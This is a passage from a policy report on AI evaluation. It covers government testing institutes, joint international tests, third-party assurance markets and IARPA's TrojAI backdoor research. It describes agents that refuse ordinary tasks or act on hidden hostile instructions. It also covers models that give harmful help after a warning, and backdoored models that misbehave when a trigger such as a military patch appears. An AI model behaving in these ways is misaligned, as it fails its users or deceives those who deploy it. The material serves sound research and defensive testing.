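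Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer given opposite instructions by the British and US governments might launch later in Britain. Companies might also become more guarded with an institute that could use what it learned against them. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the institute a right to test models and leaving penalties to a different body. The two governments would need to resolve the conflict between their instructions through diplomacy.

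Cavanaugh and Camilleri favour making the institute useful in ways that depend less on early access. They want it to support British firms that check AI systems, and to research how to verify what developers do and trace the actions of agents. It could also build on Inspect, its free software for running tests, which several other national institutes already use. These measures would make the institute more resilient, but they would not replace the lost tests, because research on agents in general cannot show what a particular unreleased model can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

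AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and the government published it on GOV.UK the next day. Its main conclusion is that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors say they are "highly uncertain" about this. Developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors say the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

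The letter is more definite about safety methods. In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors see serious weaknesses in current techniques and find "no reliable evidence" that these will be good enough for much more capable models. Their judgement deserves weight because they test the safeguards of leading models and have broken many of them.

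Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would seek an agreement on AI among the G20 countries during Britain's presidency in 2027. His principles for the agreement include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. UK AISI can verify only what developers choose to show it until a law or an international agreement requires them to show more.

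## How countries test AI together and align their methods

UK AISI and CAISSI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which ten government bodies compare how they test AI. The other members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The Network has published three joint testing exercises and a guide to good practice. It has no authority over developers, and no country appears to have agreed to accept another's certificates for AI systems.

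### What the Network is and what it can decide

Britain and the United States began working together before the Network existed. In April 2024 they agreed to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024). Later that year their institutes jointly tested two models before release, as NIST describes in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

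The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations". They did not sign a treaty, so they can agree on how to test a model but cannot block its release or oblige each other to take part.

The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator at the same time. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too, since Britain and the United States had already removed the word from their own institutes' names that year. But the new name describes the work fairly well, since even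 the first joint exercise was about testing methods rather than the safety of a particular model.

### The three joint exercises

| Date | Models tested | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | 14, in one of the three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Harmful requests; hacking tasks for Mistral Large only |
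| July 2025 | Four anonymous models, two in each part | 9, in the part on fraud and leaks | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; hacking |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics test but got different scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports 96.4% for the American institute, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean. The three teams compared code and transcripts, and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way each team's software picked out the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. On the full test of 1,319 questions, that rise would equal about 80 more correct answers.

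The teams deliberately gave the model different instructions for reading comprehension. The American team put more work into its instructions and got a score of 82.7, while the British team used basic ones and got 73.3. Both results could be right, the American score as a measure of what the model can do with help and the British score as a measure of what it does without much.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, and jailbreaks were the weakest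 area. On privacy, however, English scored below other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

This exercise also had a hacking part, led by Britain. Having learned from the pilot, the institutes agreed in advance on their software and their instructions to the model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time when they interpreted the results.

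In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks, which gave each agent 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were ordinary but contained a hidden hostile instruction, and some were ordinary but easy to mishandle, such as emailing one of two people with the same name. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

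Not every failure in these figures involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an ordinary task and, in some cases, if it could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the ordinary tasks. The institutes also ran each task only once per model and language, and with 156 tasks a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The results are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the agents were, and Seah and colleagues present them mainly as lessons in method.

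In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office varied the agents' settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling each agent's text limit per attempt from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Bugs in the test environment mattered more. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* notes that agents ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A more capable agent could have worked around these bugs, but the scores may still understate what the two models could do.

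### How automated grading and translation change a result

The institutes used language models to grade the answers and then had people grade them too. In the second exercise, the automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

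Grading agents was harder because the grader has to follow a series of actions. One grader disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. Both were usually too lenient.

The rate at which a grader disagrees with people does not show how far off the final score is. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and people pass 46 of them. The grader disagrees on 23, passing 18 that people failed and failing 5 that people passed. The resulting score is 46 + 18 − 5 = 59%, which is 13 points too high. If the 23 disagreements had been 12 wrong passes and 11 wrong fails, they would have almost cancelled out, giving a score of 47%.

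Both graders were stricter than people when grading Mandarin, and they disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Testers could still compare languages if a grader were equally lenient in all of them. With these graders, a tester could have concluded that safeguards were worse in Mandarin than in another language when only the grading differed.

Testers can correct for this by having people grade a random sample. Say the grader passes 59% of 1,000 transcripts. On 200 of them, chosen at random, it passes 60% and people pass 47%. The tester subtracts the 13-point difference and reports 46%. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques suggested in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The correction has its own margin of error and requires competent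 speakers of every language tested. It also treats the human grades as correct, although Vij and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

Translation can also change what a test measures. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to tempt the model into breaking copyright was harmless. To test agents, the institutes also had to translate software. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent cannot find the customer and fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Seah and colleagues found such mismatches despite manual checks.

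### Who does the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and the scoring followed Singapore's method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain this division of work.

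The published reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and Kenya and Canada may have preferred their roles. Still, the division of labour has a practical drawback. The automated graders did poorly in Kiswahili, and the Kenyan reviewers who were best placed to notice had little control over the graders. Nobody from an Indian institution took part in testing Hindi or Telugu. Adan and colleagues also found no published exercise more recent than the one in July 2025.

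### Agreed practices and open questions

Since then the Network has concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026 it published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Report methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.
- Match the settings to the aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
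- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Take steps to make results valid beyond the test, and state their uncertainty.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of these, but members had not settled five questions: whether a test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. By the time members met in Seoul in July, the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had published papers on priorities, disclosure and whole systems respectively, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

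The Network also completed its first full guide for outside evaluators that month. To keep results comparable, the guide says testers should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they may give each model different instructions if they want to see its best performance. They should refine those instructions on one set of questions and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for refining and the rest for the final test. On a 200-question benchmark, that leaves only 40 to 60 questions for the reported score, and at 80% accuracy the margin of error would be 10 to 12 percentage points, so a tester with a small benchmark would do well to find more questions.

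The guide covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. The members plan to work on agents next.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (now CAISSI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download it. This was a bilateral project rather than a Network exercise.

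Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, which the leading models achieved in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also used a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

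GLM-5.2, an older Chinese model, scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, after scoring 21.4% in CAISI's separate assessment that summer. A gap that small could be chance with only 41 tasks, but the 2024 pilot traced this kind of difference to software settings.

### Crosswalks and mutual recognition

A company that sells AI in several countries wants to avoid proving the same thing several times. Governments can help by providing crosswalks, which are tables that match the clauses of one document to those of another. They can also agree to mutual recognition, under which one country accepts tests or certificates from another.

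In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, which combines a process checklist with testing software. NIST has also worked on crosswalks with Japan's AI guidelines for business and with ISO/IEC 42001.

For example, Measure 2.5 of the NIST framework, on validity and reliability, corresponds most closely to AI Verify's robustness principle. The maker of the hospital's scan model could use AI Verify's software to add blur or noise to test images, record how many tumours the model then missed, and put the same results in its file for Measure 2.5. The maker would still need other evidence for that file, and artificial blur can't replace scans from the new scanner. Neither AI Verify nor the NIST framework sets a pass mark.

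Crosswalks save paperwork but have no legal effect. Mutual recognition has one, and governments have used it for other products for decades:

- Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, approved American laboratories can test radio equipment against EU rules, and European ones can test it against American rules. The two sets of rules stay different.
- More than 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept each other's security certificates for IT products, up to a limited level of scrutiny.
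- Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise cybersecurity labels on connected devices such as home cameras.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows an assessor outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country. No such agreement appears to exist for AI. A foreign buyer may choose to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that covers only how a company manages AI.

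The agreements on other products depend on settled tests and regular checks that laboratories apply them properly, and AI has neither yet. If three expert government teams can get different scores for one model on school mathematics, a regulator has good reason to ask how a foreign laboratory produced a robustness figure before accepting it.

### Political limits

NIST lists resisting burdensome foreign regulation and securing American dominance of international standards among CAISI's duties. These duties make CAISI an awkward partner for anyone who hopes that shared tests will lead to shared rules. The United States helped lead the Network's first exercise, had only a small part in the second and took no part in the third, but it did not leave the Network. NIST announced the Network's points of consensus alongside the other members, and CAISI worked closely with the British on Kimi K3.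 The United States still seems interested in joint measurement where it serves national security.

Britain has meanwhile built ties with other countries. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The British and Australian institutes reached an agreement in May, as ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) reported. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, covers technical standards and possible coordinated evaluations. None of these partners can replace American cooperation on access to unreleased models, because most leading developers are American.

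China does not belong to the Network, so the Network tests AI models in Mandarin without an institute from China. China did sign the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and it takes part in SC 42's work on international standards. In July 2025 it proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

The G7's Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, collects reports from AI developers and does not involve testing any models. Developers that adopt its voluntary code of conduct can answer a common questionnaire, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched in February 2025. The questions cover, for example, how a company identifies risks, protects its systems and governs its AI work. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers that April. Readers can compare the answers, but these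 are the companies' own accounts, so two developers could both report thorough red-teaming even if one had spent a week on it and the other six months.

The G20 agreement that Burnham is seeking would be broader. The UK Prime Minister's Office called it the "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Unlike the Network and the G7, the G20 includes both China and the United States. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it later. Independent checks would also need methods that all the members trust. Singapore helped lead all three of the Network's exercises but is not a G20 member, so Britain would have to find another way to bring in Singapore's experience.

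## How independent assurance providers are qualified and checked

Government institutes test only a few models. A hospital or employer that wants an outside opinion on an AI product usually depends on a private assessor, whom the product's maker often chooses and pays. Britain is trying to turn this work into a profession, Singapore has run a trial of it, and several American proposals would put the assessors under supervision.

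### What an outside assessor does

Suppose the maker of the hospital's scan model hires an assessor. The work has five steps:

1. Scope: the two sides agree which version of the model the assessor will examine, on which scanners, and against what criteria.
2. Access: the maker provides what the assessor needs. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists five kinds of information: the system's requirements and limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and documents on how the maker manages it.
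3. Tests: the assessor runs scans with known diagnoses through the model, tries altered images, and compares the results with the maker's own figures.
4. Report: the assessor describes the methods, the findings and anything left out.
5. Follow-up: the maker fixes the faults and the assessor tests again.

The scope of an assessment limits what the assessor can find. If the contract covers only the old scanner, even an honest and skilled assessor will report that the model finds 94 of every 100 tumours and will not discover that it finds 80 on the new one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, but the warning is fair.

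Assessors also need access to the system itself. An assessor who sees only documents can confirm that the maker has a test plan but can't check the results. Makers hesitate to share more because they worry about their trade secrets and security. One remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an outsider can test a model without being able to copy it. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for this purpose.

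Follow-up is easy to neglect, but an assessment describes only one version of a system, and the maker may update the system a month later. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper for the trade association techUK, Buckley (2026) therefore calls for continuous monitoring of AI in services such as energy and water.

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of work, so a buyer should ask which one the assessor did:

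| Type | What the assessor does | What the hospital learns | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of processes | Compares the maker's records and working practices with a policy or standard | How the maker manages its AI work | How well the model performs |
| Test of a system | Runs the system under stated conditions and measures the results | How one version performed under those conditions | How it performs on other scanners, or after an update |
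| Certificate | States in writing that a company, product or person met a standard | That the certifier found the requirements met when it last checked | Anything the standard doesn't cover |

According to Desai, the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC have announced a joint service that combines a conventional examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

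### The UK roadmap of September 2025

In its roadmap, the British science department, DSIT, identified four problems in the market for outside assurance:

- Quality: customers can't easily tell good services from bad ones. No organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
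- Skills: assessors need some combination of machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of the customer's industry. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.
- Access to information: customers withhold what assessors need, or don't know what to provide.
- Innovation: assessors see little of how developers build new systems, and investors have weak incentives to pay for new testing methods.

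DSIT then weighed three ways to raise quality. It could support certificates or a professional register for individual assessors. It could support certification of their processes, such as a method of testing for bias. Or it could rely on UKAS to accredit the firms. The work did not cover certificates for AI products.

DSIT chose to begin with individuals, mainly because certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms both need settled standards. Certifying a method while experts still disagree about it could give a false impression of consensus and would make the method harder to improve. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria for IT security, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Accreditation has a similar problem, because UKAS needs a standard to check a firm against and assessors sell many different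 services. However, DSIT thought accredited certification of management systems was feasible in the near term.

DSIT thought that work on an AI assurance profession could start straight away with a code of ethics and a list of skills, but that it was too early for a regulated profession. It suggested starting with AI auditors, whose part of the market is relatively mature. DSIT had a precedent in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security.

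The choice is reasonable, but it postpones the hardest problem, which is that AI testing has few settled rules on which to examine assessors. An accountant's qualification is valuable partly because accounting has such rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. A certified assessor could follow the code of ethics and still use a poor test, or a good test within too narrow a scope.

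### How large the British market is

The roadmap puts the market at 524 companies, about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is roughly the value of what firms sell minus the value of what they buy to produce it. The roadmap doesn't explain how economists calculated these figures. It also mentions an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms without reconciling the two counts. Independent third-party providers make up only a small part of the total, so the £1.01 billion doesn't measure spending on outside checks.

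The forecast is less reliable. DSIT expects the market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. When the government first published the £1 billion figure in November 2024, it spoke of about £6.5 billion by 2035, or growth of 18% a year. Both figures are still used. BCS's June 2026 announcement, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, gives the £18.8 billion figure, but in it techUK's director of technology and innovation refers to six-fold growth, which matches the earlier figure.

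### What the UK had delivered by late 2026

DSIT promised a consortium to lay the foundations of the profession, and launched it in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the group for an initial period of one year. The other founding members are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium has five tasks for its first year:

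- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements on access to information
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries
- recommendations on how the profession should grow and win formal recognition

The code, the skills framework and the work on access were all still in progress at the end of September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). Buckley's paper of 30 November also describes the work as unfinished. This is still within the consortium's timetable, which runs to mid-2027, but nobody can yet hold the professional certificate envisaged in the roadmap.

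Some consortium members have a commercial interest in the outcome. BSI sells certification and algorithm testing, and BCS offers qualifications in AI. A code of ethics written without practitioners' experience would probably be worse, but the consortium should say how it handles these interests, since it is writing rules for others on handling theirs.

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund has so far produced an institution, the new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL. The government announced £10.5 million for the centre in January 2026, and *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes it as a central pillar of the fund. If all of that money comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 remains for other organisations. In July, however, the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described £11 million for research, pilot projects and prototypes.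 The money may reach other organisations through the centre, but the government's public statements leave this unclear. DSIT had planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK wrote of the fund "as it opens for applications".

*Centre for AI Measurement* (DSIT, 2026) sets out the centre's contract, which requires it to speed up the creation of testing tools, research good ways of measuring AI performance, help companies validate new assurance products, and share knowledge with the sector and international partners. NPL is well suited to the work because it is the UK's national measurement institute. In September the centre was asking outsiders which testing problems it should address first, with answers due by 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

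### Accredited certificates for ISO/IEC 42001

The most developed system of checks on assessors covers certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It has three levels:

1. The national accreditor, which is UKAS in Britain, assesses the certifier.
2. The certifier, a company such as BSI or LRQA, audits the firm that wants a certificate.
3. The certified firm, such as the maker of the scan model, runs the management system.

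UKAS assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for bodies that certify any kind of management system. The standard bars certifiers from certifying a system they helped to design. This answers one of Desai's concerns about AI assessments in general, that the same firm may design the controls and then judge them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what a certifier's auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Without it, a certifier could send auditors who had only worked on factory quality systems, and they might accept a test plan that doesn't cover a change of scanner.

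Accreditors check practice as well as paperwork. In a witnessed assessment, the accreditor's staff watch the certifier carry out a real audit. In September 2025 UKAS was conducting these assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including Desai's firm Schellman, were close to completing the process, and 12 more had applications under way.

An accredited certificate is good evidence that a competent outsider has examined how a company manages AI, but it does not measure how any model behaves. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier normally returns every year but never has to run the model. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's offices or products, which a buyer can check in the scope printed on it.

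### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired specialist testing firms with organisations that deploy generative AI to test products already in use or close to it. Sixteen testers worked with 17 deployers, and the foundation published the lessons that May. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. The testers examined each whole application rather than only the language model inside it.

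The foundation drew four lessons:

- Risks depend on the use, so the two sides should first decide what is worth testing. A missing detail matters more in a medical summary than in a marketing email.
- Hardly anyone has suitable test data at the start. The testers often had to create it, with help from people who knew the work.
- Checking only the final output may not be enough. When an application searches documents and then writes an answer, the tester may need to examine the search separately to find where an error began.
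- Language models can help to mark answers, but only with careful instructions and human checks.

Outside testing is hard to standardise or sell cheaply if testers have to build new data for every customer, and the results are harder to compare. Because the pilot was a collaboration between volunteers, it gives little idea of what happens when a customer dislikes a finding. It also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the tested products caused fewer problems afterwards.

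### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Suppose a thorough assessment of the scan model takes 40 working days and a superficial one takes 10. At £1,000 a day, they cost the maker £40,000 and £10,000. If hospitals can't tell the two reports apart, the maker gains nothing by spending the extra £30,000, and the thorough assessment is more likely to find problems. Careful assessors then have to become less thorough or lose business. An auditor makes this complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would stop firms that do poor work from undercutting those that do it properly.

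On 29 September 2026, six large American AI developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai points out that the accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply with assessments of very different quality.

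Research in other industries suggests that how auditors are paid affects their results. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories, published in 2013. They left about half under the old rules, so each of those factories chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a sample of their readings checked again. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

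Auditors under the old rules often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

A 2012 study of credit ratings by Jiang, Stanford and Xie better isolates the effect of who pays, though without random assignment. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. The study found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while only Moody's charged issuers, and that the difference disappeared once both charged issuers.

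AI assessments may be more vulnerable to this pressure than pollution readings. A second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney with an agreed method, but two assessors who disagree about a model's robustness may both be able to defend their figures.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes changing who chooses AI auditors and how they are paid. Congress would create a clearinghouse with direct government oversight of AI audit firms. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign an auditor to each audit, rather than letting the developer choose one. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including new audit firms.

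In their memo, Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply vouch for their own products. They say that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors the developers select, which is slightly too strong, since government institutes also test some models. Assigning auditors is the most valuable part of the plan and the closest to what worked in Gujarat.

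Cost is one objection. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford a $500,000 assessment, but the same fee could ruin a start-up. Desai warns that an expensive process would shut out small firms and leave gaps in the market. Fees could rise with revenue, but large developers would then subsidise smaller competitors, and those large developers could leave if the scheme were opt-in.

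Confidentiality is a harder problem. A developer that picks its own assessor can satisfy itself that the firm will protect an unreleased model, but under the clearinghouse it would have to admit a firm that someone else chose. Accreditation could include a security inspection, and enclaves could limit what the assessor can copy. A developer might still refuse the deepest access, and the assessment would then be more independent but less thorough.

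The shortage of experts may be the most serious obstacle. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes a substantial gap between the demand for specialists in responsible AI and the supply. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from a British accountants' institute, one contributor says, "There's no university course for this". If only five teams could properly test a model's hacking ability, and two had recently worked for its developer, the clearinghouse would have three to choose from. Steady fees would help train more people, but that would take years.

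A less ambitious plan would change how assessors are paid without creating a federal body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund, run independently of the companies, that would require assessors to have a record in red-teaming and strong security practices. Companies could set up the fund sooner than a federal body could be created, but they could also stop contributing after a bad report.

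Both plans need developers to have a reason to take part. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the non-profit institute AVERI to promote independent audits, thinks business customers and insurers could give them one by demanding audits, according to The Decoder. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Britain shows early signs of demand from insurers, who are beginning to consider assurance when they decide what to cover, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Legislation would be more dependable than market demand. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, proposes audits of frontier developers.

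A law could also make matters worse if it set up a badly designed system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such a system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a favourable report on a narrow question could shield a developer from lawsuits over everything else.

Financial auditing shows that supervision can take decades to establish and that it needs protection of its own. *In the Arena*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), recounts that after the Penn Central railway company collapsed, a congressional report in the 1970s questioned accountants' independence and recommended an outside overseer. Congress created the PCAOB only in 2002, after the Enron scandal. American companies still pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work and publishes more than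 150 inspection reports a year.

Even this system depends on who runs it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the board's new members, or the financial regulator that oversees them, are trying to soften the findings on the largest firms. An AI clearinghouse would face the same risk. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and they want Congress to have agencies help oversee private auditors instead of doing the tests themselves. But a government that could pressure an agency's own testers could also pressure the body that accredits and assigns auditors. Published criteria and random assignment would make such pressure easier to notice.

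## Defence and intelligence research on AI robustness

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also buy AI systems built by others, but unlike a hospital, they can fund research on how to check them. In the United States, much of the public research comes from DARPA, which serves the military, and IARPA, which serves the intelligence agencies. Both mostly fund outside teams to work on one hard problem for a few years.

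### How a programme works

A programme manager, usually a scientist who joins the agency for a few years, chooses the problem and sets numerical targets. The agency explains the problem at a "proposers' day", invites bids and picks several teams. Organisations independent of the teams build the tests and score the results. At the end of each phase, the agency can stop paying teams that missed the targets. The programme closes on schedule even if no team has solved the problem.

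Much of TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden triggers in AI models, is public. IARPA held the proposers' day in February 2019 and took bids until July, according to IARPA's *TrojAI*. It chose teams led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. NIST, Sandia National Laboratories, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute did the testing. Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of AI and the task of repairing models. IARPA does not publish the programme's budget, so outsiders cannot compare the results with the cost.

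### What TrojAI tested

A trojan, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. In IARPA's example, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would miss this because the model is correct whenever the patch is absent. Buyers can rarely inspect the training data, since developers take much of it from the web and often build on models that others have published. TrojAI therefore focused on examining finished models.

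The testers had to train their own models, and made 19,264, about half of them with trojans, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In each detection round, the teams got some labelled models to learn from and sent their detection software to NIST. NIST ran it on other models the teams had not seen, using machines with no internet connection. The first round, in June 2020, provided 1,000 labelled image classifiers. Later rounds provided far fewer, in some cases one clean model and one with a trojan, because a real buyer would not have hundreds of labelled examples.

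The testers also had to make sure that the detectors were finding trojans and not the consistent errors that a badly trained model makes. They therefore made all the models as accurate as they could and trained them to resist ordinary deceptive inputs.

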